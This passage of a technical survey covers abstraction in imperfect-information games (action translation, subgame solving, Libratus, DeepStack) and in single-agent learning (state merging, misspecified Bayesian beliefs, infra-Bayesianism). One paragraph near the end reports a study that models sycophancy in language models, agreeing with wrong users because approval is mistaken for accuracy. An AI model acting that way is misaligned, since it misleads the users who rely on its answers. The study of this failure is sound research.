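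The guarantee also assumes that the solver finishes. If it stops early, the strategy may violate the safety conditions. Kubicek and colleagues encountered this when they re-solved subgames by giving a neural network extra training during play. When they started from their strongest blueprints in Leduc hold'em and the card game Goofspiel, safe re-solving slightly increased exploitability, which they attribute to limited training time and noisy estimates. Unsafe re-solving could drift from a near-equilibrium towards a best response to the blueprint, and an opponent could then exploit the new strategy. A fixed penalty for departing from the blueprint kept this drift small in their one-shot games. In games too large for them to calculate exploitability, they compared the methods in matches against separately trained blueprints. Unsafe re-solving often won these by more than safe re-solving did,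 but the opponents did not search for its weaknesses.

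## Moves that the model left out

Subgame solving adds detail to situations that the blueprint already covers in coarse form. An opponent can also make a move that the blueprint doesn't contain, such as a bet of an unusual size. The program must then either treat the bet as one that the blueprint does contain or work out a new response.

### Action translation

For years, the leading competition programs relied on action translation, which means treating a bet missing from their model as a nearby one that the model includes. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips, the opponent bets 75, and the model includes only bets of half the pot and the whole pot. A program that calls will play on as if the pot were 200 or 300 chips, when it is really 250. The opponent may also bet 75 with different hands from those the model associates with bets of 50 or 100.

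The simplest rule picks the nearest modelled size. This creates a threshold that an opponent can exploit by betting just below it, which draws the response meant for a much smaller bet. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2013), in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, showed that the rules in use at the time were highly exploitable. Their alternative, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, chooses at random between the two neighbouring sizes. If $A$ is the nearest smaller bet in the model and $B$ the nearest larger one, both as fractions of the pot, the program treats a bet of $x$ as $A$ with probability

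$$f(x) = \frac{(B-x)(1+A)}{(B-A)(1+x)}$$

and as $B$ otherwise. The probability is 1 when $x = A$ and 0 when $x = B$. For the bet of 75 chips, $x$ is 0.75, $A$ is 0.5 and $B$ is 1, so

$$f(0.75) = \frac{0.25 \times 1.5}{0.5 \times 1.75} = \frac{3}{7}$$

The program treats the bet as half the pot three times in seven and as the whole pot four times in seven.

Some basic poker arithmetic shows why the formula has this shape. A bluff of $x$ pots wins one pot if the other player folds and loses $x$ pots if the other player calls, so it breaks even when the other player calls with probability $1/(1+x)$. By this rule, a program should call a half-pot bet 2/3 of the time and a pot-sized bet half the time. Mixing the two responses in the proportions above gives

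$$\frac{3}{7}\times\frac{2}{3} + \frac{4}{7}\times\frac{1}{2} = \frac{4}{7}$$

which is exactly $1/(1+0.75)$. The mapping produces the correct calling rate for every bet between $A$ and $B$, as long as the hand ends after the call. If more betting follows, the program still has the wrong pot.

Ganzfried and Sandholm found that their mapping was much less exploitable than earlier mappings and performed about as well against programs from the 2012 competition. They also found that a program can sometimes do better if its abstraction includes poor actions and leaves out optimal ones. A designer therefore can't choose a good set of bets by judging each bet separately, as with the pathologies in Leduc hold'em.

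Claudico, the program that played professionals in 2015 in the first human-versus-computer match at no-limit hold'em, used the mapping. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em Competition* (2015), Ganzfried lists several advantages of the mapping, including that small changes to the modelled bet sizes affect it only slightly. Claudico lost the match by 91 milliblinds per hand.

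### Local best response

Lisý and Bowling (2017) introduced local best response (LBR), the method behind the large losses that Schmid reports for Hyperborean and Slumbot, in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*. LBR plays ordinary hands against a program with access to the program's strategy but not its cards.

LBR starts each hand by treating all the program's possible holdings as equally likely. Whenever the program acts, LBR looks up how often the program would have taken that action with each holding, and uses Bayes' rule to update the probabilities. It then compares its own options on the assumption that nobody will bet again after its next action. Let $P$ be the pot, $c$ the amount LBR must add to call, $f$ the probability that the program folds to a bet of $a$ more, and $w$ LBR's chance of winning if the program doesn't fold. The bet is worth

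$$U(a) = fP + (1-f)\bigl[w(P+a) - (1-w)(c+a)\bigr]$$

Folding is worth 0, and calling is worth $wP - (1-w)c$. LBR picks the option with the highest value. For example, suppose the pot is 100, there is nothing to call, and the program would fold 60% of its hands to a bet of 100. If LBR would win 20% of the time against the remaining hands, the bet is worth $60 + 0.4 \times (40 - 80) = 44$ chips. LBR bluffs instead of checking if its overall chance of winning is below 44%.

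LBR follows the rules of poker, so its average winnings can't exceed those of a true best response. Lisý and Bowling tested four competition programs that abstract both cards and bets, and a fifth, Full Cards, that abstracts only bets. The table gives LBR's winnings in milliblinds per hand. In rounds where it may not choose freely, LBR only checks or calls.

| Bets available to LBR | Rounds | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 | Full Cards |
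|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fold or call only) | All | 1,048 | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 |
| Pot, all-in | Last two | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 |
| The program's own modelled bets | Last two | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – | −536 |
| 56 sizes | All | 619 | 574 | 763 | 2,429 | 1,607 |
| 56 sizes | Last two | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 |

Each of the four competition programs loses more than 3,000 milliblinds per hand in its worst test, over four times the 750 it would lose by folding every hand. Slumbot and Act1 came second and third in the 2016 competition. The winner, Baby Tartanian8, was not available in time for testing, but Lisý and Bowling expected it to be highly exploitable too.

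Tournament results did not reveal losses this large. In 2016, the margins between the top three programs were all below 24 milliblinds per hand. A tournament measures programs only against each other, and the most successful ones shared the same basic design. Unlike LBR, none of them had access to an opponent's strategy. Rankings were also a poor guide to relative weakness. Slumbot beat Act1 in the competition, but in each program's worst test against LBR, Slumbot lost about 700 milliblinds per hand more than Act1 did.

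### How much of the loss comes from missing bets

Unmodelled bets explain little of these losses. The Hyperborean programs still lost over 4,700 milliblinds per hand when LBR used only bets that were in their models, so that no bets had to be translated. Lisý and Bowling attribute this to card abstraction. Allowing LBR 56 bet sizes raised the loss a little for the 2013 version and not at all for the 2014 version.

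Full Cards isolates the effect of missing bets because it distinguishes every hand but models only folding, calling, pot-sized bets and going all-in. Its strategy took almost two terabytes of memory, even with players starting with 100 big blinds instead of the usual 200. An opponent who uses only the modelled bets can win at most 90 milliblinds per hand from it, but LBR with 56 bet sizes won 2,403. With only a few unusual sizes (the minimum bet, all-in, and two, four and eight times the pot), LBR still won 1,849. Replacing the fixed translation rule used in these tests with random translation reduced the 2,403 loss to about 1,980, still far more than Full Cards would lose by folding every hand.

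A designer who tested Full Cards only within its own model would have judged it nearly sound. The gap between 90 and 2,403 appears only when the opponent makes a move that the model leaves out.

A low LBR score is much weaker evidence than a high one. A player who always calls has an exploitability of about 50 big blinds per hand, but LBR wins nothing from that player when LBR can only fold or call. Giving LBR more options can also lower its score, as in the two rows with 56 bet sizes, because LBR tends to bet heavily in the early rounds, which makes the program fold before it has put much money at risk.

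### Nested subgame solving

Brown and Sandholm replaced translation with a fresh calculation. When the opponent makes an unmodelled bet, their program builds a subgame that starts right after that bet, with the correct amount in the pot. It solves this subgame and adds the solution to the blueprint. If the opponent makes another unmodelled bet, the program repeats the process inside the new subgame, so they call the method nested subgame solving.

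Safe subgame solving needs opt-out payoffs, but the blueprint has no values for a bet that it leaves out. A program could translate the bet and compute a best response to the translated strategy, but this would be slow and give poor estimates. Brown and Sandholm instead use what the opponent could have earned with the best modelled action. The solver then looks for a response that makes the unusual bet no more profitable than that action. If the bet is a mistake, the solver can also use the value that the opponent gives up.

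Because these payoffs are estimates, the full safety guarantee weakens to a bound based on their largest error. If the missing bet is much better than anything in the model, the estimates will be too low and the bound will be loose. Brown and Sandholm found that a few nearly optimal actions were usually enough for good estimates.

Unsafe solving can't start after the bet, because the blueprint doesn't include that bet and so gives no probabilities for the hands a player might hold when making it. The program has to go back to the decision before the bet, add the bet to the model and solve again from there. If the unmodelled bet was the first action of the hand, the program has to solve the whole game.

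Brown and Sandholm tested these methods in flop hold'em with no card abstraction. One player could bet 0.5, 0.75 or 1 times the pot, while the other player's model left out the 0.75 bet. The table shows how exploitable the player with the smaller model was, in milliblinds per hand.

| Response to the missing bet | Exploitability |
|---|---|
| Pseudo-harmonic translation | 1,465 |
| Resolving | 150.2 |
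| Reach-Maxmargin, from the decision before the bet | 149.2 |
| Unsafe solving, from the decision before the bet | 148.3 |
| Maxmargin | 122.0 |
| Reach-Maxmargin | 119.1 |

The missing bet lay exactly halfway between two modelled bets. Translating it to one of them, even with the best available mapping, left the player almost twice as exploitable as one who folds every hand. Solving with Reach-Maxmargin instead reduced exploitability by a factor of about twelve. The differences among the solving methods were far smaller than the difference between solving and translating.

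A designer can also avoid a fixed list of bets from the start. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games with continuous actions* (2026) describes a no-limit hold'em agent that chooses its bet as a continuous fraction of the pot and rounds the result to the nearest legal amount. Only folding, calling and going all-in remain separate actions.

### Libratus

Brown and Sandholm built nested solving into Libratus. For the first two betting rounds, the program used a detailed strategy computed in advance. When play reached the third round, the program solved the rest of the game without card abstraction, and it solved it again after every further bet by the opponent.

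In January 2017, the poker program Libratus played 120,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em against four specialists over 20 days. The specialists shared a $200,000 prize according to their results, so they had reason to look for weaknesses. Libratus won by 147 milliblinds per hand and became the first program to defeat top players at the game.

Libratus's match against skilled people is stronger evidence than a tournament between programs, because the players had almost three weeks to find and exploit its errors. But the match doesn't show how much a fully informed opponent could win. The strict safety guarantee also doesn't cover Libratus's responses to unmodelled bets, because those responses depended on estimated values.

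### DeepStack

DeepStack, which researchers in Canada and the Czech Republic developed independently at about the same time, solves a new subgame every time it has to act and has no blueprint. It uses each solution for one action and then discards it (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017). Between decisions it keeps only the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given its own play so far, and an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to earn with each hand.

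DeepStack updates both sets of numbers after its own actions and after new public cards, but not after the opponent's actions. If the opponent bets 73 chips, DeepStack needs no translation because its next calculation starts from the public situation including that bet, with the limits on the opponent's earnings unchanged.

Solving to the end of the game would take too long in the early rounds, so DeepStack stops its calculation at the end of the current round and uses neural networks to estimate what each hand is worth from there. The researchers trained the main networks on 11 million randomly generated situations. They proved that the resulting strategy has an exploitability below

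$$k_1\epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the estimated values, $T$ the number of solver iterations, and $k_1$ and $k_2$ constants that depend on the game.

The proof assumes that the solver considers every legal action. To act within a few seconds, DeepStack considers only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in. Moravčík and colleagues acknowledge that this voids the proof's guarantee. The program still starts from the true pot, but it plans as if future bets will be limited to those sizes.

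The researchers measured how much such lists distort the estimated value of a hand in the final round. With only pot-sized and all-in bets, the total absolute error was 25.5 milliblinds. Adding a half-pot bet raised it to 41.4, and then adding a double-pot bet reduced it to 21.0. The pattern resembles the one for bet sizes in Leduc hold'em, although these figures are errors in estimated values, not exploitabilities.

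In late 2016, 33 professional players from 17 countries played 44,852 hands against DeepStack. It won 492 milliblinds per hand, or 486 after a statistical correction for luck. Eleven players completed the full 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. But these players were not specialists in heads-up play, and the study included no matches against the strongest earlier programs.

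LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings, by between 383 and 775 milliblinds per hand. This alone doesn't show that DeepStack has low exploitability, since LBR also lost to Full Cards when it used only modelled bets. With 56 bet sizes, LBR beat Full Cards by 2,403 milliblinds per hand, but it still lost to DeepStack by 775 when it used them in the last two rounds. DeepStack therefore appears to have removed the large weakness that translation creates. Moravčík and colleagues say that finding any remaining flaws would take a more sophisticated search.

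### Stopping the search early

A program that stops its search before the end of the game has to assign values to the situations where it stops. Chess programs use a single number for each position. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) shows why this fails when information is hidden. Its example is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which the winner gets 2 points instead of 1 whenever either player chooses scissors. In equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

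Suppose player 1 moves first in secret and searches only one move ahead, scoring each move by its value against player 2's equilibrium strategy. All three values are 0, so the search may result in always playing rock, as unsafe solving can in the ordinary game. The values are correct only while player 2's strategy stays fixed.

Brown and colleagues solve this by letting the opponent choose, at the point where the search stops, among several strategies for the rest of the game. The opponent must make the same choice in all situations they can't tell apart. If player 2 can choose always rock, always paper or always scissors, player 1's search recovers the 40-40-20 mixture. In general, the method finds part of an equilibrium strategy if the program has followed that equilibrium so far and has exact values for every strategy the opponent could adopt. If the search starts partway through the game,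 the program also needs the values the opponent could have earned on entering that part.

A program can consider only a few such strategies. The researchers tested how many it needs in flop hold'em, using an opening bet of 0.75 times the pot when the model contained only bets of 0.5 and 1 times the pot. With a single strategy for the opponent, depth-limited search was more exploitable than translation. Search can therefore do more harm than translation if it treats the opponent's later play as fixed. With more strategies, search became much less exploitable than translation, and with 16 it came close to the result for a model that had included the bet from the start. The subgames were about 10,000 times smaller than those needed to solve to the end of the game.

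Brown and colleagues then built Modicum, a program for the full no-limit game that computed its strategy in 700 core hours, compared with about two million for Baby Tartanian8. Modicum can play on a four-core processor. It lets the opponent choose from ten strategies at the end of the first round and four at the end of the second. The four are the blueprint and three versions of it that fold, call or raise more often.

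| Version of Modicum | Result against Baby Tartanian8 | Result against Slumbot |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | −57 ± 13 | −11 ± 8 |
| Search with one opponent strategy | −10 ± 8 | −1 ± 15 |
| Search with several | 6 ± 5 | 11 ± 9 |

The figures are in milliblinds per hand, with 95% confidence intervals. The designers tried to avoid bets that the opposing programs had left out of their models, so Modicum's wins probably don't come from exploiting how those programs translate such bets. But Modicum used unsafe solving throughout the first two rounds and at the start of the third, and it had only a few approximate values instead of the complete set the proof requires. The evidence for its performance in full hold'em therefore comes from match results, and there is no guarantee about its worst case.

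### Learned models of the game

All these programs start with the rules of poker. *Look-Ahead Reasoning with a Learned Model in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubíček and Lisý, 2025) introduced LAMIR, which instead learns both a model of the game and an abstraction of it from records of play. Neural networks learn to predict the next situation, the reward, the legal actions and whether the game has ended. Another part of the system groups the information sets possible in each public situation into at most $L$ clusters. During play, LAMIR searches a short way ahead in this learned game and solves again at each decision, much as DeepStack does.

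The learned model can fail in ways a hand-written one would not. When $L$ was larger than the number of real information sets, the system sometimes created two clusters for the same information set. The model could then predict a different future for each, which revealed hidden information to the player inside the model. Kubíček and Lisý changed the training to keep clusters apart. In Leduc hold'em, three clusters should be enough for the six private cards, since only their rank matters. But play got worse when they reduced $L$ from five, which suggests the system had not learned to merge equivalent cards.

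Kubíček and Lisý also compared two ways of using the same learned model in small games: solving the entire learned game at once, or solving one step at a time and using a separate network to estimate the value of what would follow. Solving the entire game was sometimes worse, mainly in Oshi-Zumo, where players make secret bids to push a fighter towards the opponent's edge of the board. They explain that this happens when the abstraction is less accurate than the value estimates, which can correct some of the errors that the abstraction causes later in the game. Searching further ahead therefore does not always help, because a deeper search relies on more of the model's predictions.

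In larger games, LAMIR played against Regularized Nash Dynamics (RNaD), which trains a network to choose actions directly and does no search during play. The games were versions of Goofspiel, in which players secretly bid numbered cards for prizes. LAMIR won between 54% and 62% of games with 10 or 13 cards. With 15 cards, it won 80% when it grouped situations by their legal actions and 62% when it grouped them by a learned strategy. Exploitability could be calculated only in the small games, where LAMIR was less exploitable than RNaD if $L$ was large enough.

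LAMIR reduces the number of situations but keeps every action, so it doesn't help with the large number of betting options in poker. It also can't model chance events, so the researchers had to supply the card deals for Leduc hold'em from the rules.

### Stratego and Fog of War chess

Stratego and Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, hide far more information than poker. In Stratego the opponent's pieces are face down, and in Fog of War chess each player sees only part of the board. The number of hidden situations consistent with what both players know can be too large for DeepStack's kind of search.

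DeepNash, a 2022 program trained with RNaD, reached human expert level at Stratego without searching during play. Its designers kept a guarantee that the training method converges, but that doesn't limit how exploitable the final network is. Kubíček and Lisý note that such agents are usually very exploitable if they don't search during play. They cite 2025 work by Zhang and Sandholm that reached superhuman strength at Fog of War chess by searching a reduced set of hidden situations.

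Kubíček and Lisý expect their guarantees to be weaker in Stratego and Fog of War chess than in Goofspiel. When LAMIR merges situations, players in the learned game can forget what they knew earlier. In Goofspiel and Oshi-Zumo, this forgetting takes a limited form that still lets CFR converge to an equilibrium of the learned game. Stratego and Fog of War chess don't meet the conditions for this, so the solver may fail to find an equilibrium even of the learned game.

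## Merged situations and errors when conditions change

In poker, a coarse model fails because a real opponent can do things the model leaves out, but a coarse model can also fail when there is no opponent. If the model merges different situations, it makes the same prediction for all of them. That prediction is an average, so it stays right only while the situations keep occurring in the same proportions.

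Suppose a warehouse robot picks up boxes with a suction gripper. It succeeds with probability 0.9 on smooth boxes and 0.1 on rough ones, but its model doesn't distinguish between them. If 90% of the boxes in the training data are smooth, the robot learns a success rate of

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

which is exactly right on average. If the warehouse then switches to 90% rough boxes, the true rate falls to $0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.18$. With 1 point for a successful grip and −1 for a dropped box, the model values each attempt at 0.64 when the real average is −0.64.

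More data from the old mix cannot reveal this problem. If smooth and rough boxes arrive in random order, the record of successes and failures looks exactly like that of a robot that succeeds 82% of the time on every box, so more data only makes the estimate of 0.82 more precise.

The record does contain a clue if the boxes arrive in batches of one kind. After one success in a new batch, the chance of another is 0.89, but after one failure the chance of success is 0.5. The merged model cannot use this difference because it predicts from the current state alone and represents both kinds of box as the same state. In an MDP, the current state contains everything in the past that helps to predict the future, which is called the Markov property. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that merging states can destroy this property, and that many different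 abstract MDPs are then possible for the same merging.

These abstract MDPs differ in how much weight they give each merged state. *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction* (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2017) defines the merged transition probability as a weighted average and requires only that the weights in each group add up to 1. In a model learned from experience, the weights come from how often the agent visited each state. The correct weights can therefore change when the agent behaves differently, for example if the robot moves to a shelf of rough boxes because its model doesn't distinguish between the shelves.

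### Whether refinement can hurt a single agent

Researchers often say that refinement can make a strategy worse only in games. Kroer and Sandholm write that abstraction pathologies "cannot exist in single-agent settings". This is true if the agent's probabilities are right, because extra information then cannot lower the payoff the agent should expect. David Blackwell and I. J. Good proved versions of this result in the 1950s and 1960s. If $z$ is the extra information and $u(a)$ the payoff from action $a$, then

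$$\mathbb{E}_z\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a) \mid z]\right] \ge \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a)]$$

The left side is the average payoff when the agent chooses after seeing $z$, and the right side is the payoff from the best single choice made without seeing $z$. The left side cannot be smaller, because an agent that sees $z$ can always ignore it.

The result can fail when the probabilities are wrong. Suppose an agent trains under three equally likely conditions. Acting scores 4 in the first, −2 in the second and −5 in the third, while abstaining always scores 0. If the agent's model merges all three conditions, acting has an average score of −1, so the agent abstains. With a finer model that separates only the third condition, acting has an average score of 1 across the other two, so the agent acts in both.

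| Conditions the model can tell apart | Payoff in the first | Payoff in the second | Payoff in the third | Training average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The third from the others | 4 | −2 | 0 | 0.67 |
| All three | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The training average rises with each refinement, as the theorem requires. But if only the second condition occurs after training, the agent with the finer model loses 2 each time and the agent with the coarse model loses nothing. More generally, the finer model does worse whenever the second condition is more than twice as likely as the first.

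The coarse model does better here by luck. The bad results from the third condition made acting look unattractive in all three, which kept the agent from harmful actions in the second. Separating the third condition removed that protection but left the other two merged. Separating all three would have been safe under any mix of conditions, so the harm comes from refining the model only partially, as it did with bet sizes in Leduc hold'em.

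Refining an abstraction can also make a single agent's value estimates worse, even when conditions don't change. Tagorti, Scherrer and colleagues proved this in *Abstraction Pathologies In Markov Decision Processes*, after setting out to prove that each step in refining a coarse abstraction could only improve the estimates.

Their first example uses a model that gives equal weight to every state in a group. With numbers filled in, the example has 100 states and a goal. State 1 leads straight to the goal with no reward. States 2 to 10 form a chain that leads to state 11, and states 11 to 100 each lead to the goal with a reward of 1. The true value is therefore 0 for state 1 and 1 for all the others. Merging all 100 states gives an estimate of about 0.99 and an average error of about 0.02. Separating states 1 to 10 from the rest gives an estimate of 0.5 for that group and raises the average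 error to 0.05.

The error rises because the refined model does not track where the agent is in the chain. At each step, it treats the agent as equally likely to be in any of the ten states, so it predicts that half of all journeys will end through state 1. But an agent that starts in the chain never reaches state 1.

A more cautious approach replaces each averaged probability with a range, which would be 0.1 to 0.9 for the two kinds of box. The planner then works out the lowest and highest value the ranges allow. Tagorti and colleagues prove that refinement never widens these bounds if every action has only one possible result, but it can widen them if results are random.

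In one example, three states each give a reward of 1 per step and have a 0.3 chance of ending the process. When the three are merged, their value is exactly $1/0.3$, or about 3.33. Splitting off one state widens the bounds on the value of the other two to 2.89 and 3.89. The split model loses the exact 0.3 because it stores a separate range for each destination, and together these ranges allow any chance of ending from 0.25 to 0.35.

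None of these examples involves a choice of action, so they show that estimates get worse but don't show whether decisions do. Tagorti and colleagues suggest that practitioners might reasonably find the result "odd but not crucial".

### Which states an agent can safely merge

Merging states is harmless if they are alike in the right way. In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman classified the existing methods by what the merged states must have in common. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises the results. The table also covers Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action from experience.

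| What the merged states share | Does planning in the merged model give an optimal policy? | Result of Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The value of every action under the best policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Yes | May not converge, but still identifies optimal actions |
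| The best action only | Not always | Can converge to a worse policy |

In the last row, the same action is best in all the merged states, but the agent can still go wrong earlier, when it chooses which of those states to enter. Suppose going left leads to a room worth 10, while going right gives a reward of 1 immediately and leads to a room worth nothing. The only action in either room is to walk on, so the two rooms share a best action. If the model merges them with equal weights, both get an estimated value of 5. Going right then appears to be worth 6 and going left 5, so the agent goes right and gets 1 instead of 10.

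The condition in the first row protects most strongly against a change in the mix. If two kinds of box have the same success rate and lead to the same later states, their average is the same in any proportion. The conditions lower in the table usually allow more merging, but checking them tends to require already having the solution that the abstraction was meant to make easier to find.

### How much approximate merging can cost

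States are rarely identical, so Abel and colleagues ask how much an agent can lose by merging states that are only similar. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and behaving optimally afterwards. If these values differ by at most $\varepsilon$ between any two merged states, for every action, then

$$V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V^*(s)$ is the best achievable value from state $s$, and $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of using the merged model's best policy in the original MDP.

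The proof has three steps. First, the merged model's action values are within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. Second, the errors for the chosen action and the best one can add up, as in the loss bound for games, so the chosen action can be worse than the best one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Third, the decision-maker may make such a mistake at every time step, and summing the discounted losses multiplies the bound by another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

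The possible loss therefore grows with the square of the effective horizon. With rewards between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below $(1-\gamma)/2$. This requires merged states to agree to within 0.05 when $\gamma$ is 0.9, and to within 0.005 when it is 0.99.

If the designer instead merges states with similar rewards and transition probabilities, the bound grows with the cube of the horizon and with the number of states. With 1,000 states and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is informative only if $\varepsilon$ is below about $5 \times 10^{-8}$.

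These bounds hold for any weights, so they still apply if the mix of merged states changes, but not if the environment itself changes, for example if the gripper wears out. They are also too loose to be useful for the two kinds of box, whose success rates differ by 0.8. Even for a single grip worth 1 point, the bound is 1.6, which is more than the robot could lose.

The bounds also assume that the designer built the merged model from the true one. If an agent instead learns the merged model from experience, many guarantees for learning algorithms may not apply. They assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, but in a merged state the next result can depend on how the agent reached that state.

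### When every hypothesis is wrong

An agent that can represent only a single success rate for all boxes has no true hypothesis to find. Robert Berk showed in 1966 where a Bayesian learner's beliefs settle in such a case. They concentrate on the hypotheses closest to the truth, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the true probability of outcome $y$ and $q(y)$ is the probability under the hypothesis. If every single rate is possible, the robot settles on 0.82.

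The learner can become almost certain of something false. Suppose the robot considers only the rates 0.5 and 0.95, and starts by treating them as equally likely. The divergence is 0.22 for the first and 0.11 for the second. After 82 successes in 100 attempts, the robot favours 0.95 by about 72,000 to 1. This confidence reflects only how much better 0.95 fits the data than 0.5 does.

Berk's result concerns a learner that watches passively. When an agent acts, its actions affect which data it sees, so Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define an equilibrium between beliefs and behaviour. The agent's strategy must be optimal given its beliefs, and its beliefs must be the best fit, measured by the same divergence, to the data that the strategy produces. They prove that if behaviour settles, it settles on such an equilibrium.

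One of their examples is a monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 and has no costs. At a price of 2, the monopolist sells 34 units on average, for revenue of 68. At a price of 10, it sells only 2 units on average, for revenue of 20. The monopolist believes that average sales at price $x$ are $a - bx$, with $a$ between 33 and 40 and $b$ between 3 and 3.5. The true values are $a = 42$ and $b = 4$, both outside those ranges.

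If the monopolist always charges 2, the best-fitting belief is $a = 40$ and $b = 3$. This correctly predicts the observed sales of 34 at that price, but it also predicts sales of 10 at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the monopolist wants to switch to 10. Always charging 10 produces beliefs that fit those sales perfectly but make 2 look better, so neither price is stable by itself.

The only equilibrium is for the monopolist to charge 2 with probability 35/36 and 10 otherwise. The monopolist believes that both prices bring in about 66.7 on average. This false belief costs only about 1.3 per period, but the monopolist would never correct it, however long trading continued.

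In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply a broader version of this idea to language models. Their version covers behaviour that keeps cycling as well as behaviour that settles. They model sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, as the choice of an agent that cannot separate approval from accuracy. Agreeing brings approval, which the agent takes as evidence that agreeing was correct. They tested six model families and report that behaviour changed with the rewards as the theory predicts.

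They conclude from this that such failures are "structural necessities" and that developers should change what a model can believe instead of only adjusting its rewards. The argument shows that a flawed world model could sustain sycophancy, but it is weaker evidence that real language models become sycophantic this way, since other causes could produce similar behaviour.

### Worlds too large for any hypothesis

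Bayesian guarantees commonly assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses to which the agent assigns nonzero prior probability. Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains why this is implausible for an agent that is part of the world it models. A complete model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, in full detail.

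Without realizability, a Bayesian agent still has one guarantee about its predictions. Suppose it scores each prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. Its total score is then at most $\ln(1/\pi(h))$ worse than that of any hypothesis $h$, where $\pi(h)$ is the prior probability of $h$. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1 in 1,000, this is about 6.9, however long the agent runs. But if every hypothesis predicts poorly, an agent that nearly matches the best one can predict poorly too.

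*Embedded Agency* adds that the agent's probabilities may not match actual frequencies, that it may badly misjudge averages and hidden causes, and that its beliefs may oscillate forever. Suppose an agent tosses a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 40% or that it is 60%. Both fit equally well, so chance runs of heads or tails repeatedly make the agent almost sure of one and then of the other.

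A guarantee about an agent's predictions also doesn't extend to its actions. AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment, predicts almost as well as any computable predictor. But the known results about how well it acts all assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is among those it considers. AIXI is also far larger than any environment it could learn about, so it offers little guidance for an agent smaller than its environment.

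Realizability is even harder to achieve when other agents are involved. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) describe two players who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class. A strategy that learns to do well against the whole class may itself lie outside it, and then at least one player's assumption is false. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a natural class that contains the strategies that learn to do well against it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) addresses this problem using reflective oracles, which are hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can consult the same device. Kosoy and Pathak say the general problem remains open.

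### Infra-Bayesianism

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel proposed infra-Bayesianism as a way to learn without a complete true hypothesis. Its hypotheses can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. In the simplest case, a hypothesis is a convex set of probability distributions, called a credal set, and the agent chooses the action with the highest worst-case expected payoff over that set.

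Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) introduces the rule with two urns. Half the balls in the first urn are red, and the proportion in the second is unknown. A Bayesian with no reason to favour either colour gives red a probability of 50% in both, so a bet that pays 100 on red is worth 50 with either urn. Many people still prefer the first urn. Under the worst-case rule, someone who knows only that 30% to 70% of the balls in the second urn are red would pay 50 for a bet on the first and 30 for a bet on the second.

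In the example with three conditions, an agent that knew nothing about their probabilities would judge acting in the first two by its worst payoff, −2, and abstain. The partial refinement would then do no harm, but the agent would miss the average gain of 0.67 if the training mix continued.

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, give the example of a household robot that can describe the movement of objects fairly well with fixed probabilities, but can describe people's behaviour only as a set of possibilities. In their framework, the environment may pick any distribution in the true set at each step, even in response to what the agent has done. The agent's regret is how far its total reward falls short of the most it could guarantee if it knew the true set.

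For several classes of problem, they prove that regret over $T$ rounds grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. The theory still assumes that at least one of the agent's partial hypotheses is true. If the robot's hypotheses all put its success rate between 0.3 and 0.9 and the true rate is 0.18, the guarantee doesn't apply. Regret is also measured against a guaranteed minimum, which is a lower standard than the usual one, the best policy for the actual environment.

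Another obstacle is that Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is computationally inefficient. Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which rewards are linear and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations that the average outcome must satisfy. They also proved that several small generalisations of this case are NP-hard, so efficient algorithms for them are unlikely to exist.

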